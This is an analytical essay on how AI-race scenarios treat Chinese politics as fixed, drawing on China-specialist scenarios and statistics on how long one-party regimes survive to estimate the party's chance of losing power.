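The agreement among these eight works is also less impressive than it looks, because their writers know one another's work. Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027 with others, advised CFG on its scenarios. So did Jeff Alstott of RAND, whom Pavel and colleagues thank in their 2025 report. That report refers readers to AI 2027 for a detailed account of how AI systems might collude. The resemblances can be close. In both AI 2027 and CFG's "Arms race", China merges its AI companies, builds a special zone beside a power station and steals the weights of the best American model in 2027.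 The assumption that Chinese politics will stay as it is could have spread in the same way, without each of the eight teams deciding on it separately.

### Reasons to leave politics out

A short timeline partly excuses some of these works for holding Chinese politics fixed, as it does AI 2027. Anthropic looks about two years ahead, and the Chinese programme in RAND's exercise lasts 12 months. The excuse is weaker for longer scenarios. If the chance of a change of leader were, for illustration, 4 percent a year, it would be about 8 percent over two years and 25 percent over seven, which is about how long CFG's longest scenarios run before their epilogue. The excuse is also weaker for short scenarios that end with an agreement, because the agreement has to last after the scenario ends.

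Scenario writers can also vary only a few factors, but they can include a succession without making it one of those factors. CFG already gives each scenario two endings and could have used one of the ten to replace China's leader by ordinary means. It would be even easier to add a line to the lists of assumptions in CFG and RAND, stating that the same people remain in charge in Beijing.

Limited expertise on China is another problem. The 26 people whom Pavel and colleagues interviewed were mainly AI experts, and the team warns that any blind spots they had may have carried over into the scenarios. Most of the advisers CFG thanks work on AI policy or forecasting, and none of the affiliations it lists is a centre for the study of China. Both groups still make claims about Chinese politics, though people without China expertise might reasonably prefer to say nothing about it rather than invent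 a purge. CFG describes a president growing "increasingly desperate", and RAND describes a party whose rule AGI makes more secure. Continuity is also a forecast about China, and defending it takes as much knowledge as defending a forecast of change. A writer without that knowledge could ask a specialist to read the draft.

A more principled defence is that the leader matters less than his circumstances. Any successor to Xi would inherit the same shortage of advanced chips, the same rival and the same reasons to want strong AI. These circumstances probably predict fairly well whether China will keep investing in AI. They are less useful for predicting how much risk a leader will take in a crisis, which makes the difference between an invasion and a blockade in CFG's "Arms race".

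Tact may be another reason these scenarios hold Chinese politics fixed, though none of the teams says so. Chinese officials and researchers would find it difficult to discuss a scenario in which Xi dies or the party loses power, and Anthropic, for example, says it wants to talk to Chinese experts about AI safety. A scenario could avoid most of the offence by describing an orderly change of leader some years from now, without naming anyone.

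The intended reader is probably the biggest reason these scenarios hold Chinese politics fixed. Most are written for people in Washington who control chip exports and research budgets but have no say in who leads China. Anthropic ends with three recommendations for American policy. A report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) proposes an exercise to test when and how the United States might stop China from developing AGI, and advises preparing to steal the technology if China gets it first. To such readers, the succession in Beijing can seem important but beyond their control.

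But the effect of Washington's choices depends on who is in power in Beijing. A threat to block China's path to AGI might persuade a secure leader to negotiate, while a leader in a succession fight might refuse for fear of looking weak. American choices can also affect China's stability. In RAND's "Mushroom Cloud Computing", the American refusal to sell advanced chips adds to the economic pressure on China, and the party's fear of losing control at home becomes one of its motives for risking war. An official deciding how far to tighten chip controls would need to know how likely that chain of events is.

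## China specialists' scenarios in which party rule weakens or changes

China specialists have also written scenarios, and in theirs Chinese politics does change. The most detailed set is *Shaky China* (2023), which the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), a research institute in Berlin, wrote for European governments and companies. It covers Xi's third term as party leader, which ends in 2027. Its baseline, the future MERICS expects if current trends continue, already includes manoeuvring over who will succeed Xi. In two of the other four scenarios, the party may return to collective leadership.

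### How MERICS built the set

MERICS developed its scenarios in 2022, with advice on method from Germany's Fraunhofer Institute for Systems and Innovation Research. The team narrowed 40 areas to 15 factors, ranging from relations with the United States to food and water supply. For each factor, it wrote two to five projections for 2027. Those for economic growth, for example, ranged from a healthy 4 to 5 percent a year to zero after an external crisis. Taking one projection from each factor gives about 149 million combinations, so the team scored pairs of projections from −2 (very unlikely to occur together) to +2 (very likely) and used software to find combinations without major contradictions. Workshop participants then turned the results into five scenarios.

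Unlike CFG, MERICS kept factors that affect one another and scored the links between them, so it could include China's political system as a factor. The three projections for that system are a succession struggle, an even greater concentration of power, and a return to the collective leadership of the decades after Mao.

The MERICS team also discussed a democratic revolution, a military coup and a return to constitutional government, but left them out. It thought a revolution was too unlikely, and its course too unpredictable, to be worth planning for. Only the first reason concerns how probable a revolution is. The team also dropped large-scale uprisings, and in the five scenarios the public hardly goes beyond frustration and passive resistance. The scenarios therefore differ in leadership, elite unity and, a little, in public unrest, but they all assume that the party stays in power.

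### Stress and control

MERICS uses two indicators to judge how likely each scenario is. The first, socioeconomic stress, covers pressure from inside and outside China, such as unemployment, debt or sanctions. The second, centralised control, is how much power Xi and the party centre hold. Both run from relatively low to extreme, and in 2023 MERICS considered both high.

"Shaky China", the baseline, covers the widest range of values. If stress rises further, "Confrontational China" or "Restrained China" becomes more likely, depending on events abroad. "Successful China" becomes more realistic if the party proves extremely good at relieving stress. "Reformist China" would require power to become much less centralised, which MERICS thought almost impossible at the time. MERICS gives no percentage likelihoods for any of the scenarios. The table summarises all five, mostly from the full accounts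 in MERICS's *Scenario descriptions* chapter.

| Scenario | Growth | Leadership | Technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaky | About 4 percent | Xi unchallenged, but the succession preoccupies the party | Progress slows; strong in surveillance, weak in basic research |
| Confrontational | Flat or negative | Xi concentrates power further | Cut off from the West; China builds a separate system |
| Restrained | About 2 percent, chaotic | Insiders blame Xi and plan for the time after him | Blocked from advanced technology; innovation stalls |
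| Successful | 4 to 5 percent | Xi strong enough to extend his rule again | Breakthroughs, and less dependence on other countries |
| Reformist | About 2 percent, healthier | Collective leadership returns | China rejoins global research and supply chains |

More stress doesn't always weaken the leader. "Confrontational China" is the most stressful of the five scenarios, with war over Taiwan apparently imminent, but MERICS expects little change in the political system because the party has spent years preparing for that kind of struggle. The West also puts pressure on China in "Restrained China", but that scenario is more dangerous for Xi because many party members hold him personally responsible for the trouble. Anyone writing an AI scenario that includes an economic shock would therefore have to decide whom the elite blames for it.

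### Technology as a result of politics

In these scenarios, technology depends mainly on whether foreigners will sell it to China and how much the party interferes with research. MERICS scored each factor's influence on each of the others from 0 (almost independent) to 2 (strong interdependence). The political system's influence on the other factors totals 20 out of a possible 28, more than any other factor's. Its influence on China's capacity to innovate scores 1.5, while innovation scores only 0.5 for its influence on the political system. Technological independence and China's digital reach both score 0 for their influence on the political system.

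Those numbers are plausible for batteries or high-speed rail over five years, but much less plausible for the kind of AI in AI 2027, where technology brings down the party. MERICS's list of events that might push China from one scenario to another includes Xi's death, a revolt inside the party, the loss of semiconductor supplies and a quantum breakthrough in either China or the United States. It doesn't include AI, although MERICS mentions AI as one of China's technological successes and published the list more than six months after the release of ChatGPT.

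### What has happened since

The baseline has held up fairly well on politics and the economy. Xi is still in charge, and Thomas and Tsering expect him to present himself as indispensable again at the 2027 congress. MERICS (2025) reported in November that investment in China was collapsing. In its list of risks for 2026, MERICS described high urban youth unemployment, a large gig economy and local governments that could not afford better welfare. It still thought protests were unlikely to grow into wider instability, because the state could prevent them or crack down.

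The baseline now looks too pessimistic about technology. MERICS (2025) surveyed 766 China experts and observers in the autumn of 2025, and nearly 80 percent expected China to make "major" or "very major" progress in AI during 2026. These are expectations, mostly from people in Europe, and fewer than 4 percent of respondents were in China. But they don't fit a baseline in which China's progress slows.

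The broad Western coalition needed for the "Restrained China" scenario has not formed. MERICS found that Europe and the United States had difficulty cooperating on China and that Washington and Beijing preferred to deal with each other directly. In October 2025 the two governments agreed to pause China's new export controls on rare earths, minerals that many high-tech products need. MERICS had noted in 2023 that Beijing wanted chokepoints to match those the West held over it.

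By late 2025, China combined the baseline's weak economy with some of the technological progress of "Successful China". It also had a small, temporary version of the truce with Washington that MERICS had placed in "Reformist China", but without the reform. This mixture is consistent with MERICS's warning that no scenario would come true in full. A truce without reform suggests that an AI agreement with China needn't wait for a more liberal leadership. However, MERICS expects worries about discontent at home to make Beijing less willing to compromise abroad, and a worsening economy could make the next deal harder.

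### Whether central control helps a regime survive

MERICS treats Xi's control as a source of strength that also creates risks. Bad policies last longer because nobody can easily challenge the centre, and campaigns ordered from the top leave local officials little room to experiment. By contrast, in one scenario in *Global Trends 2040*, a long-range forecast by the US National Intelligence Council, China's centralised rule is an asset.

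*A World Adrift* is a 2021 scenario from the US National Intelligence Council, part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). In it, the pandemic, debt and climate disasters leave the democracies divided and slow-growing. China has many of the same problems but adapts better, which the council attributes to social cohesion, agile central direction, a record of providing jobs and services, and a system that represses competing voices. China becomes the world's largest economy by 2030, and by 2035 it has forced Taiwan into talks on unification. Party rule does not change during the scenario. The protests of late 2022 against China's Covid controls, which came after the scenario was published, make the claim about cohesion harder to accept without qualification.

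RAND's older work on China does include a failing regime. In *China's Grand Strategy* (2020), Scobell, Burke and colleagues described four possible Chinas in 2050: triumphant, ascendant, stagnant and imploding. According to Lo, a South China Morning Post reporter, a triumphant China would have achieved all its goals and an ascendant one only some of them. A stagnant China would have failed in its ambitions, and in an imploding one the regime would be under threat. RAND, which receives US government funding, advised Washington that the most prudent course was to prepare for a triumphant or ascendant China. That is sensible for a military planner, but it reflects a judgement about which future would be most damaging to neglect, as well as which is most likely.

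Scobell and colleagues considered an ascendant or stagnant China most plausible, according to the study's key findings, reposted on the blog Diplomatizzando (2020). They thought a triumphant China the least likely of the four scenarios, since it would require three decades without a major crisis and leave little margin for error. They also thought implosion unlikely, because China's leaders had so far been good at planning, overcoming crises and adapting.

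The second argument relies on the party's record of managing crises, which several leaders built up, mostly under the collective system that Xi has since dismantled. Xi would turn 97 in 2050, so each of RAND's four futures almost certainly includes at least one succession. The party may manage it as skilfully as it managed earlier crises, but its record is weaker evidence for this because the rules have changed.

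An Australian paper from the same year gives a reason to doubt that the skill has lasted. In the National Security College's *China 2030* (2020), written to help Australian policymakers think about the future, the party used to allow just enough freedom to find out where trouble was building up. Under Xi, zero tolerance has been replacing that practice. Officials who fear the party's displeasure may hide bad news from it, a problem the college calls "authoritarian blindness". It also warned that China could go through sustained turbulence when Xi leaves office or falls ill, because he had named no successor. (*After Xi*, a separate study, has scenarios about the succession alone.)

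Centralisation probably makes the party more or less durable depending on the type of problem. A central leadership can move money and police quickly once it knows what is wrong, but it may be among the last to find out. AI could help leaders learn of problems sooner, as it does in RAND's "Authoritarian Advantage" world, or make them less informed if frightened officials decided what data the system received.

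### A plan for the party's collapse

In *China after Communism*, a 2025 collection from the Hudson Institute, a conservative American think tank, Yu calls a sudden collapse of the regime "not entirely unthinkable". He cites slow growth, an ageing population, unsold apartments, youth unemployment, corruption and trouble abroad. MERICS lists most of the same weaknesses but thinks the party can survive them. In his summary, Yu describes the book as "an exercise in possibilities" and neither gives a probability for the collapse nor explains how it would happen.

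The Hudson Institute is openly hostile to the party and wants China to become a constitutional democracy. One contributor to its report, Gordon Chang, predicted the party's fall in a 2001 book. But someone who thinks collapse is unlikely could still want a plan for it, as a city may plan for a large earthquake. The report's chapters propose using American special forces to support a provisional government, disbanding army units linked to repression, and calling a convention to write a new constitution. One chapter discusses what might happen to the secret police if central authority broke down.

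No chapter is about AI, but Ryan Clarke's chapter on biological weapons deals with a similar problem. He proposes simultaneous operations against all suspected laboratories to secure their perimeters and safely remove or destroy whatever is inside. Soldiers could surround an AI data centre in the same way, and chips are hard to carry off in large numbers. Model weights are harder to secure, because an engineer or intelligence officer could have copied them before the soldiers arrived. Some of China's leading models are already public.

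Clarke argues in his other chapter that a new government should repudiate the party's "illegitimate" debts. A government willing to do that, even one far friendlier to Washington, might not feel bound by an AI agreement the party had signed.

### What specialists expect now

In the summer of 2026, most specialists in one small group thought China could cope. *How China can muddle through to superpower status* (Bland, 2026), a column for Semafor, describes a workshop at Chatham House, the British think tank where Bland directs research on Asia. About 20 people from government, business and academia were given a scenario in which China is an unrivalled economic and technological superpower in 2036, and had to work backwards to explain how it got there, a technique called back-casting.

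The participants easily listed the usual obstacles, including local government debt, youth unemployment, Xi's concentration of power and the lack of a succession plan. But when Bland's team asked whether these could stop China's rise within ten years, all but a few said no. They expected exports to bring in enough money to manage bad debts, and they thought the party was institutionalised and united enough to get through some turbulence when the leadership changes.

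The exercise is biased because people who start from a successful China tend to find reasons for its success. A workshop that started from a party split in 2031 might have produced an equally convincing account of how the split happened. The exercise also assumed that the United States would keep turning inward and that Europe would stay divided. Still, most participants found the original picture highly plausible, though they were free to disagree.

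AI mattered more to their optimism than it had to any of the older scenarios. They expected robots and AI to make up for the shrinking workforce while creating enough new jobs to keep young people content. The National Security College had been less sure. It cited a 2018 estimate that AI would replace 50 million full-time jobs in China by 2030, and pointed out that software doesn't earn wages or pay taxes. Both effects are possible, but if the job losses come years before the new jobs, the new jobs won't do much to keep graduates content in the meantime.

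### What Chinese scholars can write

In *China rises in an unstable world*, von Sydow (2026) of the Swedish National China Centre examined forecasts in about 60 academic articles, think-tank reports and other scholarly texts published in China since early 2022, leaving out texts that looked like propaganda. Political instability may be the most frequent driver of change in these forecasts, but it occurs in the United States and the West, while China appears as a rising power with time on its side. Xia Qingjie, an economist at Peking University, predicts that by 2040 China will be the world's largest economy and its most technologically advanced country. Like many of the other forecasters, he treats technology and economic strength as central to the balance of power.

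Chinese scholars almost certainly can't treat the party's rule as a variable in published work. Von Sydow notes that censorship affects everything published in China and presumably removes arguments that make the party-state uncomfortable. The forecasts don't discuss whether Taiwan will become part of China or remain separate, though war over Taiwan is a common topic. He thinks the question is probably too sensitive. The party's own future must be an even more sensitive subject.

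His survey can't settle the matter, however, because it covered China's place in the world, its relations with the United States and Russia, and the future of Europe, rather than Chinese domestic politics. Von Sydow also left out most conditional statements of the form "if X, then Y", which is how a cautious scholar would be most likely to raise a change of leader. Some may discuss it in private or in papers for officials. CISS, a centre at Tsinghua University, likewise asked only about external risks when it consulted dozens of senior experts for its ranking of the risks facing China in 2026. Chinese scholars' silence about a succession or a split in the party is therefore very weak evidence of whether they expect one.

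### The five Chinas with fast AI

None of these sets of scenarios combines changes in Chinese politics with rapid progress in AI. MERICS's scenarios stop in 2027. In the council's "A World Adrift", technology fails to provide solutions. The Australian college discusses AI mainly in terms of jobs, surveillance and industrial ambition, though it also asks whether technology companies that resented the party might organise into a rival centre of power. Even Bland's participants seem to have imagined AI as a very productive but ordinary technology.

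MERICS's two indicators, central control and stress, can still be used to consider what rapid AI progress might change. Suppose that by 2030 AI can do most office work and much of the research needed to improve AI, and that Chinese models are a few months behind American ones. Central control would probably rise at first, because better surveillance would let the party watch more people with fewer officials. The effect on stress is harder to predict. AI could raise growth enough to pay for pensions and welfare, but it could also put graduates out of work and make Washington more determined to cut off China's supply of chips. China would move towards the "Confrontational China" scenario if stress rose along with control, and towards "Successful China" if stress fell. It might move towards the first for several years before turning towards the second.

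In "Shaky China", AI would make winning the succession more valuable, because the next leader would inherit systems that could watch his rivals and perhaps replace many of the officials he depended on. Factions would have reason to place allies in the AI companies and the ministries that supervise them. AI development would probably continue, because every faction would want strong AI. Xi could still sign an agreement, but other governments would want to know whether his likely successors supported it.

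In the "Confrontational China" scenario, AI would add a second possible cause of war, because either side might fear that the other was about to gain a decisive lead in it. Sanctions would cut off chips and slow Chinese AI overall, while the army took a larger share of what remained. Xi and a small circle would make the decisions, so it would be clear who was in control. Xi would have the authority to accept limits on military AI, but both sides would find it hard to trust the other's inspectors.

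AI's effect on the "Restrained China" scenario depends on whether China can get enough chips. If the best AI needs far more than China can make or smuggle, the country would suffer from foreign progress without sharing in the growth, and Xi's critics would have another failure to blame on him. MERICS expects a government in this position to ease regulation or hand some decisions to the provinces. This could give AI companies more freedom, and local governments might protect their own data centres from orders to shut down. Xi might need sanctions relief badly enough to want a deal, but be too weak at home to be seen making concessions.

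Fast AI would make "Successful China" easier to reach. MERICS thought that a fundamental improvement in China's ability to innovate would take more than five years, but AI that could do research might shorten that. MERICS's *China in 2026* says China hopes AI will strengthen its export-driven economy, but warns that other countries may resist the exports. If Xi succeeded, he could enforce an agreement on nearly every data centre in the country, but he would have less reason to sign one while China was gaining ground. More would also depend on his health than in any of the other scenarios.

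AI would make "Reformist China" easier to start but harder to complete. A serious AI accident or mass unemployment could be the internal crisis that MERICS says this scenario needs. But a new collective leadership would have to give up some of the control that AI had just made easier, and each member might worry that another would secretly keep it. If the leaders did give it up, Chinese developers could again buy foreign chips and work with foreign researchers, so progress might speed up. This leadership would probably be the most willing of the five to sign an agreement on AI, but it would have less control over the companies that had to comply.

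## The Soviet collapse and the survival record of one-party regimes

MERICS left revolution out of its scenarios because it thought one too unlikely, and RAND's China team considered implosion improbable, but neither gave a percentage. We can make a rough estimate from the record of other ruling parties, including the Soviet Communist Party, which ruled for 74 years and then lost power within a few years.

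### How the Soviet party fell

When the Politburo chose Mikhail Gorbachev as general secretary in March 1985, the Soviet party had no organised opposition at home and commanded thousands of nuclear weapons. Less than seven years later, the party was banned in Russia and the Soviet Union had broken up.

Gorbachev tried to revive the Soviet system by relaxing censorship, cutting back the party's central apparatus and, in 1989, holding partly competitive elections. Dozens of party officials lost. A few of them had run unopposed, but voters could cross out the only name. The party gave up its constitutional monopoly on power in 1990. In August 1991 hardliners including the defence minister and the head of the KGB tried to seize control, but the coup collapsed in three days, after troops failed to storm the Russian parliament. Boris Yeltsin, president of the Russian republic, suspended the party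 soon afterwards and banned it in November.

Few specialists had expected the Soviet collapse. Most knew that the economy was in trouble but thought the regime would survive. There were exceptions. The American diplomat George Kennan wrote in *The Sources of Soviet Conduct* (1947) that if something broke the party's unity, the country could turn overnight from one of the strongest into one of the weakest. In a 1970 essay, the dissident Andrei Amalrik asked whether the Soviet Union would survive until 1984, and predicted that a war with China would destroy it. It collapsed seven years after that date, without such a war. The specialists' mistake was mostly about timing. The weaknesses had been visible for two decades, and for nearly all of that time a forecast of continuity had been right.

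Slow growth made reform attractive, but it can't explain why the party fell when it did, because growth had been slowing for years without threatening the leadership. North Korea's ruling party survived even a famine in the 1990s. In the best-supported explanation, the main cause was Gorbachev's reforms, which removed the penalties for disobedience before he had found another way to hold the country together. Steven Solnick, in *Stealing the State* (1998), compared what followed to a bank run. Once officials saw others go unpunished for taking the assets they managed, they hurried to do the same. Mark Beissinger, in *Nationalist Mobilization and the Collapse of the Soviet State* (2002), showed how nationalist protest in one republic encouraged protest in the next.

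China is much less exposed to the kind of nationalism that helped break up the Soviet Union. Russians made up only about half of the Soviet population, while Han Chinese make up over 90 percent of China's. A "bank run", in which officials rush to seize the state assets they manage, is easier to imagine in China. If the managers of Chinese data centres stopped fearing Beijing, they could take chips and model weights for themselves, as Soviet managers did with their factories.

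The Chinese party has studied the Soviet collapse since it happened, and its conclusions have changed. In *China's Communist Party* (2008), the American political scientist David Shambaugh described earlier studies in which many party researchers blamed a rigid economy, a dogmatic ideology and a party out of touch with society. They wanted China's party to adapt. In remarks to officials in late 2012, which later leaked, Xi instead blamed wavering beliefs and an army that no longer answered to the party, and complained that nobody had been brave enough to resist.

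Xi's reading fits the last three years of Soviet rule better than the twenty before them. A party that follows it is unlikely to fall the way Gorbachev's did, by loosening control, but may repeat the stagnation that made Gorbachev's reforms seem necessary. Xi also can't be sure his successors will share his view. Gorbachev rose through a party that promoted people for orthodoxy, and his colleagues chose him by the normal procedure.

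### What counts as a regime, and how regimes end

The Soviet collapse is a single case, so it can't provide a probability of regime collapse. *New Data Set* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) records 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. It defines a regime as the formal and informal rules that determine which group a country's leaders can come from and who influences the choice of leader and policy. By this definition, Iran has had two autocratic regimes since 1925, the monarchy and the rule of the clerics, with no democracy between them. China has had one since 1949, under several leaders.

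Geddes and colleagues count a regime as over when one of three things happens. Somebody from outside the ruling group wins an election and takes office. A coup, uprising, rebellion or invasion brings in a government that follows different rules. Or the rulers change the rules so much that leaders come from a different group. This definition is slightly broader than the end of Communist Party rule. If Chinese generals took over and kept the party as a façade, Geddes and colleagues would probably count that as a new regime.

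Geddes and colleagues sort regimes mainly by who controls policy, appointments and the security services. A party controls them in a dominant-party regime, a group of officers who can restrain one another in a military regime, and one man in a personalist regime, whether he is an officer or a civilian. Half of all the regimes lasted less than 14 years. For military and personalist regimes, the median was 8 years. The text doesn't give a median for dominant-party regimes, but it says they last about as long as unbroken spells of non-democratic rule, for which the median is 23 years.

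Some form of coercion contributed to more than 60 percent of the breakdowns of dominant-party regimes and more than 80 percent of those of personalist regimes. How a regime ends is closely related to what follows it. Fewer than one in five forced breakdowns led to democracy, compared with nearly three-quarters of those that came about through elections or rule changes by insiders. Geddes and colleagues warn that they haven't controlled for other differences between these countries. Still, their figures are relevant to the ending of *AI 2027*, in which protests and a coup in China lead to elections. Coups and uprisings have mostly led to another autocracy, which might have different plans for the country's AI and no interest in the treaty its predecessor signed.

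Dominant-party regimes that break down have been more likely to become democracies since the Cold War ended. About two in three did so between 1990 and 2010, though over the whole period since 1946 another autocracy was the more likely result. *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* uses a much larger dataset of more than 2,000 regimes since 1789 and finds no steady trend in how often regimes break down. Breakdowns have come in cycles, and the most common kinds have been coups and transformations guided by the rulers themselves.

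### From lifetimes to a probability

The hazard rate, h, is the chance that a regime that has lasted until now ends within the next year. If h is the same every year, the regime survives one year with probability 1 − h, two years with probability (1 − h)², and t years with probability (1 − h)ᵗ.

The data suggest that h, the annual probability that a party regime ends, is about 3 or 4 percent. Half of party regimes survive 23 years, so (1 − h)²³ is about 0.5 and h is about 3 percent. The 4 percent estimate uses an earlier, smaller dataset from *Authoritarian Breakdown* (Geddes 2004), which covers regimes that had lasted at least three years and had ended by 2000. Single-party regimes had lasted nearly 24 years on average, compared with 15 for personalist regimes and 8.5 for military ones. If the hazard rate is constant, the average lifetime is 1/h, so 24 years gives about 4 percent.

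If a party regime has a 4 percent chance of ending each year, it has a 0.96⁵ or 82 percent chance of surviving 5 years and a 0.96¹⁵ or 54 percent chance of surviving 15. At 3 percent a year, the chances are 86 and 63 percent. The table also includes a 1 percent rate for a very durable regime and the rate of about 8 percent implied by the 8-year median for military and personalist regimes.

| Hazard rate per year | 3 years | 5 years | 10 years | 15 years | 20 years |
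|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 97% | 95% | 90% | 86% | 82% |
| 3 percent | 91% | 86% | 74% | 63% | 54% |
| 4 percent | 88% | 82% | 66% | 54% | 44% |
| 8 percent | 78% | 66% | 43% | 29% | 19% |

The 4 percent figure is almost certainly too high, because it leaves out every regime that was still in power in 2000, including China's. Suppose, for example, that six out of ten regimes ended after an average of 24 years, and the other four are still in power after 60. Counting only the six gives a rate of 1/24, or 4.2 percent a year. But all ten have been in power for a combined 384 years, so the true rate is 6/384, or 1.6 percent a year.

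Geddes also left seven regimes out of the 24-year average because a foreign power kept them in office. Most were in Eastern Europe, and they lasted 34 years on average. They fell when Moscow stopped protecting them, a danger China doesn't face.

### Why the number is uncertain

China's party has been in power for 77 years, and hardly any comparable regime has lasted that long. Four communist governments have passed their seventieth year: those of the Soviet Union, North Korea, China and Vietnam, counting Vietnam's from 1954. Together they have governed for about 21 years beyond that age, and one of them, the Soviet Union's, fell. That is a collapse rate of 4.8 percent a year, but the usual 95 percent confidence interval for so small a count runs from roughly 0.1 to 27 percent. These data are too sparse to show whether parties become fragile in their seventies, as the Soviet case might suggest.

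The regimes also didn't fall independently. Of the 16 communist countries in 1988, Geddes and colleagues count only five in which the old regime survived the crisis that followed. At a risk of 4 percent a year, two or three of the 16 would have been expected to fall over the next four years, but 11 did. A party regime's risk is probably well below average in most years and far above it in a few. China came through the worst such period on record, which counts in its favour. But a scenario in which advanced AI disrupts many countries at once would be another such period, so an average taken mostly from quiet years would understate the risk.

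It is also unclear which row of the table China belongs in. Geddes calls a regime single-party if the party helps to shape policy, is the main route to political office and state employment, and runs working branches at the local level. China's party clearly meets the last two conditions. But Geddes and colleagues define personalist rule by one man's discretion over policy and appointments, which describes China under Xi better than under his predecessor. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2018) found that party-led regimes last less long as power becomes more personal, and that the death of a dominant leader is especially likely to cause a crisis. But the Soviet and Chinese parties survived the deaths of Stalin and Mao. Putting today's China in the 8 percent row would be too pessimistic, because it would ignore a party with 100 million members.

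The economy also affects whether one-party regimes survive, though less than people often assume. In Geddes's statistical model, single-party regimes became noticeably less stable only when income per person was falling by about 3 percent a year. Military regimes were already fairly unstable when growth was below about 5 percent. By this measure, the 2 percent growth imagined in MERICS's "Restrained China" would be bad for Xi but not much of a threat to party rule.

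### Why some parties last

Geddes's explanation is that party officials do better by sticking together. Rival factions in a ruling party may dislike each other, but their members keep their jobs only if the party stays in power. Officers in a military regime, by contrast, can return to their barracks and still have a career. Ruling parties also tend to respond to trouble by bringing in potential opponents and giving them some of what they want.

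Kailitz and Stockemer (2015) point out that relying on this kind of loyalty is hazardous in practice, presumably because people who support a regime for its benefits may leave when the benefits stop. Majalla's *Paths to Power*, a review of a later book by Geddes and her colleagues, mentions that patronage fills a party with opportunists who care little about its ideology, though autocracies run through such parties still last twice as long as the rest. The Soviet officials Solnick describes were opportunists of this sort. Kailitz notes in *The Ideocratic Trap* that communist regimes outlast other one-party autocracies with similar organisations, which, if true, means that organisation can't fully explain how long they last.

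*Authoritarian Resilience* (Nathan 2003) gives the best-known explanation specific to China. Nathan admitted that he and many other China specialists had expected the party to fall after the protests of 1989. He attributed its survival to institutions, or rules that constrained even powerful people. Promotion depended more on merit, party ideologues interfered less with the officials who ran the economy, and ordinary people had more ways to complain and take part. Above all, the party had learned to replace its leader in an orderly way. Hu Jintao, who took over from Jiang Zemin in 2002, had been heir apparent for ten years. The Politburo had agreed informally in 1997 not to give senior leaders another term after the age of 70, and the army had no say in the choice of leader.

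Some of Nathan's evidence was weaker than it looked. In a 1993 survey that he cites, 94.1 percent of respondents agreed that they should trust and obey the government, but an unknown share of them may have been hiding their real political views because stating them was dangerous, a practice called preference falsification. He also expected Jiang to give up the chair of the Central Military Commission along with his other posts, but Jiang kept it until 2004.

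Nathan thought the new rules would reinforce themselves because nobody was powerful enough to overturn them. Xi has since become powerful enough. He will be 74 at the 2027 congress, has no designated successor, and has moved power from the government back to the party. Nathan had doubts even before most of this happened. *The Chinese Political Order* quotes him as saying, around the time Xi took over, that specialists increasingly agreed the regime's resilience was "approaching its limits".

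Yet the party has now governed for more than a decade without several of the institutions that were supposed to explain its survival. Perhaps they mattered less than Nathan believed, or perhaps they matter mainly when power changes hands at the top, which hasn't happened since 2012. The second possibility is more worrying for a long scenario, because the party would appear stable until the next succession.

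In *Revolution and Dictatorship* (2022), Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way looked to the origins of autocracies to explain why some last longer than others. They compared autocracies founded since 1900 and added case studies. About twenty of the regimes came out of violent social revolutions, and these lasted nearly three times as long on average as the others. In their account, revolutionaries attack powerful interests at home and abroad and provoke a violent reaction, often a war. This reaction destroys some revolutionary regimes. Those that survive end up with a united elite, a loyal army and police, and no independent organisations that could lead an opposition.

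China fits this account well, but so did the Soviet Union, which still fell. Levitsky and Way expect the elite's unity to weaken as the founding generation dies. Gorbachev was the first Soviet leader born after the revolution. In 1989 the decision to use force in Beijing lay largely with elderly veterans of the Chinese revolution, including Deng Xiaoping. Xi was born in 1953, four years after the party took power, so any benefit that depended on shared memories of the civil war has mostly gone. The loyal army and the lack of organised rivals may last longer, since neither depends on those memories.

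### The case for decay

Gilley (2003), who had written a book about China's leaders with Nathan, disagreed with him in the same issue of the *Journal of Democracy*. In *China's Changing of the Guard* (2003), he accepted that the party had strengthened its institutions during the 1990s but thought that they fell far short of what a rapidly modernising country needed, and that corruption, bad government and instability remained common.

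The political scientist Minxin Pei has developed this argument the furthest. In *China's Trapped Transition* (2006), he argued that gradual reform had left officials in control of the most profitable parts of the economy, which gave them reason to block further reform, and he expected long stagnation as a result. For *China's Crony Capitalism* (2016), he studied more than 200 corruption cases in which officials had colluded with one another and with businesspeople, and concluded that the regime was in an advanced state of decay. Court cases and press reports are a reasonable source for how corruption works, but they are less useful for measuring whether it is getting worse, because an anti-corruption campaign like Xi's produces more cases even if corruption isn't increasing.

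Shambaugh had earlier described the party as adaptable, but came to believe that political stagnation had set in after 2009, as *The Chinese Political Order* recounts. In "The Coming Chinese Crackup" (*Wall Street Journal*, March 2015), he wrote that the endgame of party rule had begun. His signs included wealthy Chinese moving abroad, harsher repression, officials who only went through the motions of loyalty, corruption, and stalled economic reforms. He expected the decline to be long and messy and didn't say when it would end.

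Most of the weaknesses Pei and Shambaugh describe may be real without having the consequences they predict. Shambaugh treats repression as a sign of insecurity, while Levitsky and Way count a strong coercive apparatus among the reasons such regimes last. The dispute is over whether the party's ability to control people is declining faster than its need to control them. No survey or economic statistic measures this directly, and the Soviet party's ability to control people looked sound until Gorbachev stopped using it.

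### Scoring the predictions

Some forecasters gave dates. In "The Coming Chinese Collapse" (1995), Jack Goldstone, a scholar of revolutions, predicted a terminal crisis within 10 to 15 years. In "The Short March" (1996), the economist Henry Rowen expected China to be a democracy by about 2015, because countries with the income he projected for China were usually democracies. In *The Coming Collapse of China* (2001), Gordon Chang predicted that the state would collapse within five years, perhaps ten. When the ten years ran out, he acknowledged the error and moved the date to 2012. All four dates have passed, and the party is still in power. Pei wrote in 2013 that a democratic transition within 10 to 15 years was highly probable. That range ends in 2028, so his prediction could still come true, though hardly anyone now expects it to. Shambaugh's article gives no date, so it can't be scored.

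The Soviet Union also outlived predictions of its end, including Amalrik's. In 1984, someone could have cited those failed predictions as a good reason to dismiss such forecasts, but the Soviet Union collapsed seven years later.

The party's survival in the 25 years since Chang's book is strong evidence against the view that it was close to collapse in 2001. A regime with a hazard rate of 10 percent a year has only a 7 percent chance of lasting 25 years, compared with 47 percent at a rate of 3 percent and 78 percent at a rate of 1 percent. Survival is therefore about eleven times as likely at 1 percent as at 10, but less than twice as likely at 1 percent as at 3. This means the failed predictions do very little to distinguish a very durable regime from an ordinary party regime, a difference that matters a great deal over 20 years.

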